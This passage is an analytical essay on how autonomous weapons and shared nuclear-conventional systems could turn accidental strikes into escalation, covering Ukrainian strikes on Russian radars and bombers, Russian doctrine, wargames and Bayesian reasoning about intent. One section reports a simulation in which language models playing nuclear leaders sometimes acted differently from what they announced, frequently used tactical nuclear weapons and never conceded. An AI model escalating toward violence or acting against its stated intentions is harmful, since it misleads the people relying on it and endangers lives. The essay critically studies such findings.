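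His argument starts with equipment that serves both nuclear and conventional missions. American warning satellites and radars watch for nuclear missiles and also help intercept conventional ones. *Reducing the Risks From Nuclear Entanglement* (Acton, Li and Zhao, 2018) adds that Russian warning radars also track objects in space, and that some Chinese missile bases run both nuclear and conventional brigades.

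Because this equipment is useful in a conventional war, the other side has a reason to attack it. *For Better or for Worse* (Acton, 2019) calls such strikes "incidental attacks" because the attacker means to disrupt conventional operations but also damages the nuclear command system. Even a few hits could make it harder for the United States to detect an incoming nuclear attack, since it cut costs after the Cold War and kept fewer spare systems. Acton found too little public information to judge whether Russia and China did the same.

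The country under attack may then misread the attack's purpose. In Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear*, Acton imagines Russia attacking American warning satellites so that its conventional missiles can get past defences in Europe. "But from our perspective, it looks like Russia is preparing for nuclear war," he said.

This belief puts a government under pressure to act early. Russian or Chinese leaders might fear losing their weapons unless they use them, a condition that strategists call crisis instability. They might also take precautions, such as sending mobile missiles out of their bases, which Washington could mistake for preparations to attack.

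The United States plans to limit the damage from a nuclear war by destroying as many enemy weapons as it can, and it needs satellites and communications to find them. American leaders who saw those systems failing might decide they had to strike before they lost the option. Acton calls this the "damage-limitation window". In a preface he added later, he says he doesn't think such strikes could disarm Russia or China. He argues that leaders in a large war may still be reluctant to give up the option, partly because they may not understand how badly it would work.

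An attacker can also hit the nuclear forces themselves by mistake, since several Chinese missiles have nuclear and conventional versions that look alike. At sea, a navy hunting ordinary attack submarines may seem to be hunting the ones that carry nuclear missiles. Acton and colleagues expect uncrewed underwater vehicles to make this worse, because navies will take more risks with a vessel that has no crew.

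This argument is about what leaders might do, and no war has tested it. Arbatov, Dvorkin and Topychkanov write in *Entanglement* that Russian politicians and military experts underestimate the danger because they assume that any escalation would be deliberate. But a leader who assumes this is less likely to accept that a radar was hit by accident.

How much a strike ought to alarm a government depends on how often such strikes happen in wars that stay conventional. Say there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the enemy is preparing to disarm you, and that an enemy doing so would hit a certain radar 90 per cent of the time. (These odds are made up.) After a hit on the radar, the chance that the enemy is trying to disarm you is:

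- 0.9 per cent, if an enemy fighting a conventional war would hit the radar 10 per cent of the time: 0.0009 ÷ (0.0009 + 0.0999)
- 47 per cent, if the radar has so little conventional use that such an enemy would hit it only 0.1 per cent of the time: 0.0009 ÷ (0.0009 + 0.000999)

Sharing equipment gives the enemy more reasons to attack it, but also provides the owner with an innocent explanation for the attack. That explanation helps only if decision-makers know about it, so Acton considers raising awareness among officials the simplest way to reduce the risk.

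### What autonomy adds

Israel's Harpy, an autonomous weapon that dates from around 1990, circles over an area until it detects a radar's signal and then dives at the source. The signal shows that a radar is switched on, but not whether its data goes to an air-defence battery, a nuclear headquarters or both. A camera that recognises antennas has the same limitation.

Large warning radars are fixed and their locations are well known, so an army can program its weapons to avoid them. It can't exclude mobile missile launchers by location. China's DF-26 and Russia's Iskander missiles can reportedly carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and neither software nor a person could tell which from an image of the launcher. An intelligence officer might know that the launcher's unit has a nuclear role and call off the attack, but a drone searching out of contact couldn't receive that order.

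In June 2025 Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, examined how AI outside nuclear weapon systems could lead to nuclear war. They note that just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised to keep humans in control of nuclear launch decisions. These promises don't cover a conventionally armed drone that uses AI to find a nuclear launcher.

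Some researchers worry that autonomy will make weapons better at destroying an enemy's nuclear forces by helping them find mobile missiles, submarines and command posts. That could make crises less stable and the attacker bolder. But destroying a dispersed arsenal still takes a great deal of conventional or nuclear firepower, and the researchers expect large, varied arsenals to stay fairly secure in the near term. They are more concerned about smaller forces, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea.

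Simple arithmetic supports that distinction. If searching drones had a 90 per cent chance of destroying each launcher, independently, they would have about a 35 per cent chance of destroying an entire force of 10 (0.9¹⁰). With 100 launchers, on average 10 would survive, and the chance of destroying them all would be less than 1 in 30,000. Real searches aren't independent, because one good decoy might fool every drone and one software improvement might expose every launcher. A government that isn't sure how good its enemy's software is may plan as if all its launchers could be found. Chernavskikh and Palayer think fears about increasingly autonomous American conventional weapons are probably part of the reason China is building more nuclear weapons.

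Their other concern is AI that advises the government under attack. They describe such software as good at sorting data but poor at inferring intentions. Judging whether a drone hit a radar by mistake requires inferring intentions. Automation bias is also harder to resist in a hurry, and leaders in some countries would have less time than those in others. Russia and the United States keep some missiles ready to launch within minutes, whereas China and India have typically stored warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime, so there would be more time to correct a mistaken alarm there.

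### Radars, bombers and satellite centres

Ukraine has attacked several parts of Russia's nuclear forces and warning system since 2024. In late May 2024, its drones targeted two radar stations that watch for ballistic missiles. At Armavir in southern Russia, satellite images confirmed damage to at least one of the site's two radars (Liang, 2024, *Ukraine Strikes Russian Early-Warning Radars*). At Orsk, some 1,500 kilometres from Ukrainian-held territory, the images showed signs of fire around the site but no damage to the radar.

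Ukrainian officials said the radars were monitoring Ukraine's forces, drones and missiles. This is possible for Armavir but doubtful for Orsk. Acton calculated that Armavir could help detect ballistic missiles fired at a narrow part of southern Ukraine that includes Crimea, and Ukraine had begun firing American ballistic missiles at Crimea the month before. The Orsk radar faces Kazakhstan and covers the Middle East and western China, so it was much more like the hypothetical radar with almost no conventional use.

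The United States told Ukraine that it was concerned about the attacks. Dmitry Rogozin, a Russian senator, speculated that Washington might have directed them, and on 3 June Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov threatened an "asymmetrical response". Russia was exercising its tactical nuclear forces at the time, but RFE/RL reported that the exercise began before the Armavir attack, so the attack can't have prompted it.

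In July 2024, Ukrainian intelligence sources told Babel that a drone had hit a Tu-22M3 bomber at Olenya, 1,800 kilometres from Ukraine. A much larger attack on 1 June 2025 used drones hidden in trucks to hit several bomber bases.

Ukraine said it had destroyed or damaged 41 aircraft. The Slovak newspaper Pravda repeated that figure in *Ďalší zásah. Kyjev hlási útok na základne s lietadlami*, but warned that nobody could verify it independently. American officials at the time estimated that the drones had hit about 20 aircraft and destroyed about 10. Russia's defence ministry admitted only that several aircraft had caught fire. The American estimate is probably the most reliable because it came from neither of the warring sides. Even 10 bombers is a serious loss for a fleet that Russia can't easily replace.

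Ukraine's claim that AI took over when drones lost their signal has not been independently confirmed. President Zelensky said 117 drones took part in the attack, each with its own pilot. If so, people chose which aircraft to hit, and the software at most helped the drones reach them. That would be terminal guidance or backup navigation, not an autonomous attack. SIPRI lists both the bomber bases and a warning radar as targets of "AI-enabled" drones. Liang mentions drones but not AI in the radar strikes, and a drone can reach a fixed building without AI.

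President Putin told President Trump that he would have to respond to the attack on the airfields. Days later Russia fired more than 400 drones and 40 missiles at Ukraine and said this was a response to Ukrainian "terrorist acts". Russia had already been launching raids of similar size, so it's hard to say how much of this was retaliation.

On 24 June 2026 Ukraine said it had hit two satellite communications centres used by the Russian military, one at Dubna near Moscow and one in the Vladimir region. It did not say whether it had used drones or missiles, and Novikov (2026), in *Ukraine's latest long-range strikes on Russia hit a major natural gas plant*, could not verify the claim. The Bulgarian news site Vesti.bg carried another Ukrainian claim of a hit on Dubna. The two reports probably describe separate attacks, because Russia reported shooting down 301 drones on the night Vesti.bg covered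 and 323 on the night Novikov covered. Nobody has shown publicly that either centre carries orders to nuclear forces.

Ukraine claimed that its latest attack, on 25 November 2026, put three MiG-31 jets out of action at the Savasleyka air base, according to The Straits Times' *Ukraine says it struck a major Russian air base, damaging five planes*. Some MiG-31s carry the Kinzhal, a hypersonic missile that can reportedly take a nuclear warhead. That week Ukraine's defence minister also said his forces had hit 16 ballistic-missile launchers over several months. He didn't give the type, but Russia's main launcher for ballistic-missile attacks is the Iskander. Ukraine targets these launchers because Russia uses them to fire at its cities, but any one of them could in principle also have a nuclear role.

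| Attack | Damage | Evidence on guidance | What Russia did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning radars, May 2024 | At least one radar at Armavir, none visible at Orsk | Drones, no details | Threatened an "asymmetrical response" |
| Bomber bases, June 2025 | 41 aircraft claimed, about 20 by American estimates | Pilots, with AI as a backup, according to Ukraine | Large air raids on Ukraine |
| Satellite centres, June 2026 | Not verified | Weapon not stated | No immediate comment |
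| Savasleyka, November 2026 | Five aircraft claimed | Weapon not stated | No immediate comment |

On the first day of the 2026 war, Iran also damaged an American warning radar, the large AN/FPS-132 in Qatar. The War Zone's *Iranian Attacks On Prized Missile Defense Radars Are A Wake-Up Call* (2026) reports a hit on at least one of the radar's three faces. Iran said it had used a missile, but Ynetnews cites assessments that it was probably an exploding drone. The attack was part of a campaign that damaged or destroyed at least 228 structures or pieces of equipment at American sites, by a count in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Because Iran has no nuclear weapons, the Americans had no reason to think it was preparing the way for a nuclear attack, but they would have had to consider that possibility if Russia had hit the same radar.

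The closest call between two nuclear states came in May 2025, when explosions hit Pakistan's Nur Khan air base during fighting with India. The base is a few kilometres from the headquarters that oversees Pakistan's estimated 170 warheads. The Express Tribune's *Indian attack on Nur Khan base prompted US intervention* relays a former American official's view that Pakistan has long feared an attack meant to destroy its nuclear command. Western media also reported that Indian bombs fell near Kirana Hills, a rumoured nuclear storage site, but India denied it, as The Week's *A year after Operation Sindoor* (2026) recounts. Whatever India's intended target, Pakistan could easily have suspected that the strike on Nur Khan was aimed at its nuclear command. Nothing published suggests that a weapon chose the target autonomously.

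### Russia's conditions for using nuclear weapons

President Putin approved a new nuclear doctrine in November 2024, six months after the radar attacks. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024) has five conditions that make nuclear use possible. Two concern ballistic missiles and weapons of mass destruction. The other three could apply to conventional attacks like Ukraine's:

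- An enemy acts against critical state or military infrastructure, and losing it would disrupt Russia's nuclear response.
- Conventional aggression creates a "critical threat" to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus.
- Russia receives reliable data that aircraft, missiles or drones have taken off in a massive attack and crossed its border.

The infrastructure condition most closely fits an attack on a warning radar or a nuclear communications centre. The 2020 doctrine had a similar clause, which was in force when the drones reached Armavir. But the revised doctrine loosened the test for conventional attacks, which previously had to threaten "the very existence of the state" and now need only pose a "critical threat", as the Arms Control Association's *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine* explains. Chernavskikh and Palayer read the explicit mention of drones as a sign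 of Russia's concern about Ukrainian drones crossing its border.

Another new clause treats aggression by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear state's support as a joint attack. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, says Putin proposed it to dissuade the West from helping Ukraine. The clause matters here because Ukraine could never disarm Russia alone, so a strike on a Russian radar becomes much more alarming if Moscow believes, as Rogozin suggested, that Washington ordered it.

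Russia also lists attacks on "environmentally hazardous facilities" among the military risks that its nuclear deterrence is meant to counter. These facilities presumably include nuclear plants and large dams. The list does not set out grounds for nuclear use, but a stray drone at the Kursk nuclear plant could count as one of the listed risks.

Ukraine may already have met some of these conditions, if they are taken literally. An attack with more than 300 drones in one night could count as a massive attack across the border, but Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. The text leaves the decision to the president and makes uncertainty about the scale, time and place of nuclear use an official principle. A commander therefore can't safely rely on it to predict what Russia will do or tolerate.

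### Why no nuclear response followed

The record is evidence against the more alarming versions of Acton's theory. Russia lost bombers and part of its warning system and responded with threats and conventional raids. The Nautilus Institute's *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia* examined crises between India and Pakistan up to 2025 and found no signals truly intended to show preparations for using nuclear weapons.

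The Ukrainian attacks were unusually easy to understand, though. Ukraine chose the targets, claimed the hits and usually gave a reason. It was striking bombers that had been launching missiles at its cities, and it had no nuclear weapons to follow up with. Russia still had enough submarines and land-based missiles that no one in Moscow could seriously think the country had been disarmed.

An American drone looking for conventional launchers near the Chinese coast might destroy a nuclear one by mistake. The United States has the means to follow up with a nuclear attack. Washington might honestly say that it had not meant to hit the launcher, but it might not yet know why the drone had done so. China would have the wreckage that could explain the mistake, and would have to decide whether to believe the American account while the war continued.

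One such mistake would probably be survivable, because losing a single truck would not disarm a nuclear power. A mistake shared by a whole fleet of drones is more dangerous. If every drone's target profile matched a type of launcher that both nuclear and conventional units use, China could lose a dozen nuclear launchers in an afternoon, which would look very much like a deliberate attack on its nuclear forces.

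There are also too few cases to be reassuring about rare events. If each attack on nuclear forces carried a 5 per cent chance of a nuclear response, ten attacks would still probably pass without one. The record does show that a hit on a bomber or a radar does not always lead straight to nuclear war.

### Whether a struck warhead could explode

A drone or missile that hits a nuclear warhead is very unlikely to cause a nuclear explosion. For that to happen, the conventional explosives around the warhead's plutonium must go off in a precise pattern that compresses it evenly. An impact or a fire would normally set them off unevenly and blow the plutonium apart.

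The US Defense Department requires its warheads to be "one-point safe". This means that if the explosives detonate at any single point, the chance of a nuclear yield greater than about 1.8 kilograms of TNT must be no more than 1 in a million. The department also limits the chance of an unintended nuclear detonation in accidents such as crashes and fires to 1 in a million. Many American warheads use explosives that are hard to set off, but some older designs do not. Other nuclear states publish much less, so outsiders can't check that their weapons are as safe.

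A strike on nuclear weapons is more likely to scatter plutonium than to cause a nuclear explosion, as an American accident showed. In January 1966 a B-52 bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs collided with a tanker aircraft over Palomares in Spain. The conventional explosives in two of the bombs went off on impact and scattered plutonium over about 2 square kilometres, but there was no nuclear explosion. Another bomb landed nearly intact, and the US Navy recovered the fourth from the sea. American crews shipped away about 1,400 tonnes of soil and vegetation, but some plutonium stayed behind, and parts of the area were still fenced off decades later.

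Two years later another B-52 crashed on the sea ice near Thule in Greenland after a fire on board. The explosives in all four of its bombs detonated, again without a nuclear explosion, and contaminated the ice and the wreckage. The United States then stopped keeping nuclear-armed bombers in the air on alert.

A fire can spread plutonium from a warhead even if its explosives don't detonate. In 1960 a nuclear-armed missile burned in its shelter in New Jersey, the warhead melted, and firefighting water carried plutonium a short distance from the building. Missile trucks carry large amounts of fuel, so a burning launcher with a nuclear warhead could cause similar contamination, or worse if the explosives also detonated.

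The harm from plutonium scattered by a strike on a warhead would be far more local than the harm from a burning spent fuel pool. A warhead holds a few kilograms of plutonium and none of the caesium or iodine that makes a reactor release dangerous. Plutonium does most harm when people inhale it as dust, so those at risk would mainly be soldiers, firefighters and people living nearby and downwind.

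Most of the targets hit since 2024 probably contained no warheads. Radars and satellite centres have none, and analysts generally believe that Russia's bombers don't carry nuclear weapons from day to day. Long-range missiles on mobile launchers do carry them. If a drone hit one of these missiles and set off radiation alarms, laboratories could show that the radiation came from scattered plutonium and not a nuclear explosion, because an explosion also leaves fresh fission products. But commanders would hear the alarms before they had the results.

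## Whether an accidental strike would start a wider war

A government that learns of radiation alarms at a military base, or of a reactor running on its last generators, will want to know whose weapon did the damage and whether anyone ordered the strike. If it gets those answers wrong, a malfunction could start a war. Military accidents have been common and nobody has identified one that started a war, which is fairly reassuring. But people aimed or fired the weapons in nearly all of those accidents, and leaders usually had hours or days to work out what had happened.

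### From a mistake to a war

Suppose an autonomous drone destroys the transformers at a nuclear plant because its target profile matches any large transformer. Several more things have to happen before the war widens. With invented odds for each, they are:

- The government that owns the plant blames a particular state: 90 per cent
- It decides that the strike was deliberate: 40 per cent
- Public anger and military advice lead it to retaliate: 50 per cent
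- The other state hits back harder: 30 per cent

Multiplying these odds gives about a 5 per cent chance of a wider war. Much of the safety comes from judging intent and deciding whether to retaliate, which both depend on people having time to argue. If an automatic system fires at the drone's launch site before anyone has met, only the first and last odds apply, and the chance rises to 27 per cent.

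The odds affect one another. For example, a government facing furious crowds may find it easier to believe that the enemy struck on purpose. The type of site matters too. A nuclear plant running on diesel generators may go for days without a casualty, which gives engineers time to repair the power line and diplomats time to talk. A breached dam could kill hundreds of people before anyone knows whose weapon hit it. A damaged warning radar might kill nobody, but because conventional and nuclear forces can depend on the same radar, generals could still demand a decision within minutes.

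### Weapons that react to each other

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) makes the best-known argument that machines could escalate a conflict without leaders deciding to. It describes two hostile states that deploy swarms of autonomous weapons close to each other during a crisis, before anyone has fired. The software has to react to signs of an attack within a split second, because a side that waits may lose its swarm. Sunlight mistaken for a rocket flame, a sudden manoeuvre or a malfunction could then start the shooting. Neither side can test in advance how the swarms would interact, because it would need the enemy's software as well as its own.

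Altmann and Sauer point out that civilian software already escalates like this. In 2011 the pricing programs of two Amazon sellers raised the price of an out-of-print biology textbook to $23.7 million before one of the sellers noticed. Simple rules can produce such a price. If one program always sets its price at 99 per cent of the other's, and the other always sets its price at 127 per cent of the first's, each round raises the price by about 26 per cent. A $100 book passes $23 million after 54 rounds.

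Retaliation can grow or shrink depending on how strongly each side responds. If each side answers every attack with one that is 20 per cent larger, the attacks grow by 44 per cent per round (1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44), where a round is one attack by each side. If one side instead answers with half of what it received, the attacks shrink by 40 per cent per round (1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6), even though the other side still answers with more. One side can therefore end the exchange by holding back enough, provided its weapons cannot retaliate before it decides to.

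The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law suggests automatically restricting military AI systems once fighting passes a set intensity, much as circuit breakers suspend trading on stock markets. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, automated trading helped send American share prices plunging until circuit breakers suspended trading and stopped the fall. Altmann and Sauer see a difficulty with the comparison because no authority stands above two warring states as one does above traders on a stock exchange. A state could install its own circuit breaker, but it would worry about being the only one to pause.

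During the Cold War, American and Soviet warning systems gave false alarms of nuclear attack, triggered in one case by sunlight on clouds and in another by a training tape. Each time, people had enough time to check again, and they held back from retaliating. Altmann and Sauer fear that armies will give up such checks to gain speed.

Their argument is convincing for two swarms facing each other, but less so for a stray drone. A drone that hits a power station by mistake has no opposing swarm to set off, so runaway escalation can start only if the other side has weapons that retaliate automatically. They acknowledge that the mechanism would not work against an enemy without autonomous weapons. Unlike a runaway book price, a swarm battle is also limited by the number of drones. Once those ran out, leaders would have to decide whether to send crewed ships and aircraft, probably before many people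 had died on either side.

In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) describe both benefits and risks of automation. It has made airliners and nuclear power plants safer, and they think it could do the same for parts of a nuclear command system by processing warnings faster, passing on orders accurately and giving leaders more time. But a warning system that its operators don't understand could mislead them, and automation bias would make them slow to question it. Conventional autonomous weapons add pressure to fight at machine speed.

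They expect the most fearful governments to use AI in the riskiest ways. A state that doubts it could retaliate after a nuclear attack has more reason to accept brittle software than a state with many nuclear-armed submarines. Worryingly, the same state is also likely to mistake an accidental strike on its forces for a deliberate attack.

Leaders can lose the time that automation saves if the enemy's weapons also arrive sooner. For example, software might identify a false alarm in one minute instead of ten, but weapons that arrive nine minutes sooner would cancel that gain.

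### Wargames with uncrewed weapons

No war has yet tested these arguments, so researchers have turned to wargames. RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) reports one of the few built around autonomous weapons. Players represented China on one side and the United States, Japan and South Korea on the other. An article by the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research body, describes their moves.

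Early in the game, Japan and the United States held exercises near the disputed Senkaku Islands with their ships' missile defences on full automatic. China only watched. Then its AI adviser sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, which baffled the American players. When the blockade failed, China began a submarine campaign and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. It also shot down uncrewed aircraft hunting its submarines. Japan and the United States then sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths of the game. China fired missiles at their fleets, causing damage and casualties, and the fleets withdrew. The American players said they would have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers next.

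RAND concluded in its summary that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation, but it is hard to find a moment in the foundation's account when speed caused it. The American players misunderstood an odd decision by the Chinese AI, and the Chinese players seem to have assumed that destroying machines was safe. Both are good reasons for concern, but neither is the split-second chain reaction that Altmann and Sauer describe. There was also only one game, and no version without autonomous weapons to compare it to.

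RAND concluded that escalation is most likely when machines make the decisions and people are under fire, and least likely when those roles are reversed. A stray autonomous drone at a power station fits the first case, because software picks the target and the plant's workers are in danger.

Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, has better evidence on how people respond when they lose a machine. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. The two cases differ in many ways, so Lin-Greenberg ran an experiment, reported in *Wargame of Drones* (2022), that varied only whether the aircraft had a crew.

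Twenty-eight people with military experience played a war game in seven teams. In every game, a fictional country called Katunia shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over an ally's territory, and the team had 30 minutes to plan an American response. Four teams were told that the aircraft was a Predator drone. The other three were told that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people aboard had died.

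All three crewed-aircraft teams recommended military strikes, and none of the four drone teams did. Lin-Greenberg doesn't claim statistical significance from seven games, but if three of the seven teams would have recommended strikes regardless of the type of aircraft, the chance that they would be exactly the three crewed-aircraft teams is 1 in 35, or about 3 per cent.

The players' conversations fit the result. An officer on a team that had lost a crew said, "The gloves are off." Players on the drone teams joked, and one team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." The drone teams still wanted to deter further attacks, and proposed diplomatic protests, fighter escorts or a show of force.

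In the games, the loss of the crewed aircraft also involved four deaths, so either could have explained the stronger response. A follow-up survey of 158 American officers separated the two. The officers chose a stronger response to the loss of a crewed aircraft than to the loss of a drone, even when they read that the pilot had been rescued.

Lin-Greenberg's games tested how teams responded to losing an aircraft to enemy fire, not how a country would respond if another country's weapon accidentally hit its power station. The games also had no live opponent, so they couldn't show the two sides retaliating in turn. If deaths matter most, a country should respond to a stray drone that wrecks a transformer much as the teams responded to losing the Predator, and much more angrily to one that floods a valley. That is plausible, but the games did not test it.

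Lin-Greenberg showed in a separate wargame that restraint after the loss of a drone can also encourage people to shoot down more of them. The Chinese players in RAND's game likewise kept shooting down drones until they provoked an attack on one of their own crews. MIT's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* quotes Lin-Greenberg's later view that drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder", meaning that states can hurt each other in small ways that would be too dangerous with crewed aircraft.

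Others expect automated weapons to make escalation more likely. The Forge, an Australian defence site, cites a report by CNA and research by Jonathan Panter for this view, but notes that CNA's case was largely conceptual and had no real examples. The experimental evidence therefore favours restraint, but it covers remotely piloted drones and is weak evidence about weapons that pick their own targets.

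Public anger is harder to simulate in a wargame, and surveys have only begun to measure attitudes to mistakes by machines. In *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025) ran three experiments on a representative American sample. They varied how much the machine did by itself and measured support for using force, trust in the weapon, and blame for the drone's operator when a mistake killed civilians. *Algorithmic Aversion?* tests whether concerns about accidents, responsibility and dignity change people's opinions of "killer robots". *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* studies opinion in several countries and includes the risk of hitting the wrong target.

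All of these experiments measure whether people accept such weapons and whom they blame. To study retaliation, researchers would have to tell people that a foreign drone had hit a power station in their own country, vary whether a pilot or software had made the mistake, and ask what their government should do. Until someone runs that survey, any claim that voters would forgive a machine more or less easily than a pilot is a guess.

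### Language models as national leaders

Much of the alarm in 2026 about AI and escalation came from a simulation at King's College London, described in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). Three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games with 329 turns in total. On each turn, both models announced what they intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

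Both sides sent nuclear signals, such as alerts or demonstrations, in 95 per cent of the games. The models used tactical nuclear weapons in 64 to 86 per cent of their games, depending on the model. Only three games reached all-out nuclear war.

Payne tested models as decision-makers, not as the software in a weapon, but his simulation included accidents. Occasionally it replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only that model was told the change was unintended. Two of the three all-out wars resulted from these accidents. Each time, GPT-5.2 had already chosen an extreme nuclear action, and the accident raised it to the top of the escalation scale.

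An online critique, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, argues that this rule was unfair to the models. According to the critique, nuclear-level actions had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of an accident, accidents could only escalate them, by one to three steps, and there were 46 accidents in the 21 games. The objection is a good one, because a real malfunction can also make an attack fail. The two worst accidents also ended their games immediately, so the opponent never had to decide whether to believe it was an accident, which is what matters most after a stray strike.

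Two of Payne's other findings are more relevant to accidents. No model ever chose any of the eight concessions on offer, even when it was losing, but after a real accident somebody usually has to apologise, pay or accept a loss. GPT-5.2 also escalated further in games with a deadline, where its median peak was 900 on a scale up to 1,000, compared with 175 in games without one. Payne cautions that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the particular scenarios they came with.

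The models may also have been responding to how the game was set up. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, simulated a border crisis at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in which AI players set their own goals and described their moves freely. The players avoided war, even when one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. That side turned to nuclear use only when League and Dawson told it to settle the dispute on its own terms.

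They ran each version only a few times and say they can't tell which difference from Payne's design mattered. Together, the studies are a reason to test language models much more before letting one advise a president on a suspected accident. The studies don't show that governments would react as the models did.

### Three accidents that did not spread

Governments have shown restraint after three real accidents, for quite different reasons. None of the accidents involved an autonomous weapon hitting the wrong target on its own.

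The USS Vincennes shot down the airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, on 3 July 1988. Crootof and the Stanley Center both say that the warship's Aegis combat system misidentified it. But the US Navy's investigation found that Aegis had correctly shown the airliner climbing, while members of the crew reported that it was diving towards them.

Washington at first said, wrongly, that the airliner had been descending and was outside its commercial route, which made its explanation harder to believe. Many Iranian leaders concluded that the attack was deliberate, but they still did not widen the war. Iran was exhausted after almost eight years of fighting Iraq, and the US Navy had destroyed several Iranian vessels that April. Some Iranian leaders feared that the United States was about to join the war openly. About two weeks after the shootdown, Iran accepted a UN ceasefire resolution it had resisted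 for a year. Iran took its complaint to the Security Council and the International Court of Justice, and in 1996 the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million.

So Iran held back because it was weak, and belief in an accident had little to do with it. A more powerful country that reached the same conclusion about intent might have acted very differently.

On 9 March 2022 an Indian cruise missile flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistan and came down near the town of Mian Channu. India took two days to admit that it had fired the missile by accident during maintenance. It later dismissed three air force officers. Bloomberg reported that Pakistan had prepared to fire a similar missile back, but held off because its first assessment suggested that something was wrong.

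The missile carried no warhead, killed nobody and was the only one launched, and the two countries were not fighting at the time. Pakistan said that its air force had tracked the whole flight, which lasted less than seven minutes. Pakistan could see all of this without India's help, and it made the launch unlikely to be an attack. The same missile would have looked much more like an attack during the fighting of May 2025.

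A missile killed two people in Przewodów, Poland, on 15 November 2022, while Russia was bombarding Ukraine. The Associated Press, citing an American intelligence official, reported that Russian missiles had crossed into Poland, but withdrew the report the next day. Poland belongs to NATO, so a Russian attack could have drawn the whole alliance into the war.

Polish leaders put some units on higher alert and waited for evidence. Within hours, President Biden said that the missile's path made a launch from Russia unlikely. The next day Poland and NATO concluded that it was probably Ukrainian, although President Zelensky at first insisted that it was not. Good radar coverage and the habit of consulting allies restrained NATO until then. The finding ended the question of retaliation, because nobody in the alliance wanted to punish Ukraine for defending itself. If the missile had turned out to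 be Russian, Poland would also have had to judge whether the strike was deliberate.

In all three cases, leaders took at least several hours to decide on a response, and no weapon fired back automatically. Horowitz and colleagues, who looked at a longer period, also know of no accidental war, although accidents have often raised tensions between countries.

Pre-emptive wars, in which a state attacks because it thinks its enemy is about to, are also rare. *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (Reiter, 1995) found only three since 1816: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea in 1950 and the Arab-Israeli war of 1967. An accidental strike would be most dangerous if it convinced a government that a larger attack was coming, but leaders have evidently had that fear many times without striking first.

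Reiter's count is less useful for a war that has already begun. Most stray strikes would happen during a war, when an army needs no new decision to start shooting and the fighting can widen to a new country, type of target or type of weapon. The strikes on Ukraine's nuclear sites have not brought another country into that war, which is some evidence for restraint even in wartime.

### Telling an accident from an order

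Rosatom argued that optical-fibre control ruled out an accident at Zaporizhzhia in May 2026. The underlying reasoning is sensible, because a hit is stronger evidence of a deliberate order when accidental hits are rare.

Suppose a government thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its enemy has ordered a strike on a certain power station. If the enemy has, the chance of a hit is 50 per cent. If it hasn't, a stray weapon may still hit the station with some smaller chance, a. After a hit, the chance that the enemy ordered it is:

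(0.1 × 0.5) ÷ (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × a)

With a 1 per cent chance of an accidental hit, the result is 0.05 ÷ 0.059, or 85 per cent. With a 10 per cent chance, it is 0.05 ÷ 0.14, or 36 per cent. (All of these figures are invented.)

If both armies know that autonomous drones often hit the wrong target, a government that truthfully says a strike was an accident is much more likely to be believed. But so is a government that lies, because it can order a strike on a power station, blame the software and point to a real record of similar errors.

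Once that excuse is available, governments may order more of these strikes. If the chance of an order rises from 10 to 25 per cent, belief that a hit was intentional goes back up from 36 to about 63 per cent. Honest governments would then lose much of the credibility they had gained, because others had lied.

| Chance that the enemy ordered a strike | Chance of an accidental hit | Belief in intent after a hit |
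|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 85% |
| 10% | 10% | 36% |
| 25% | 10% | 63% |

A second hit on the same site is normally strong evidence of intent. If accidents were independent, it would raise the probability that the strikes were deliberate from 36 per cent to about 74 per cent. But drones that share software also make the same mistakes. If the first drone mistook the plant's transformers for a military target, the next one probably will too. If a second hit is 50 per cent likely whether the strikes are accidental or deliberate, the probability of intent stays at 36 per cent. People tend to treat repeated strikes on one building as proof of a plan, but that would no longer be a safe inference with a fleet of identical drones.

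The fibre at Zaporizhzhia means that a pilot was probably flying the drone, so an accidental hit was less likely. Even so, the 1 per cent case leaves a 15 per cent chance that nobody ordered the strike. Ukraine denied carrying out the strike, so there was no Ukrainian claim of an accident to assess. A government has to admit that a weapon was its own before it can say that the weapon malfunctioned, and neither side has been very willing to admit this at nuclear sites.

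Governments and militant groups may also make false claims for other reasons. A militant group might take credit for a stray drone to look powerful. A government that has been hit might insist the strike was intentional because it wants more weapons from its allies, or accept a doubtful claim of an accident because it doesn't want to fight. Iran had strong reasons for restraint in 1988 whatever it believed, and NATO would have been relieved by almost any explanation that did not involve Russia. A government's public statements about intent are therefore weak evidence of what it thinks.

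Officials can also make false statements by mistake, as Washington did about the airliner's course. An autonomous weapon makes such errors more likely, because its owner may not know why it selected the target. If officials hastily say the drone was aiming at a nearby barracks, and the other side examines the wreckage and finds that it wasn't, their true claim that the strike was an accident would look like a cover story.

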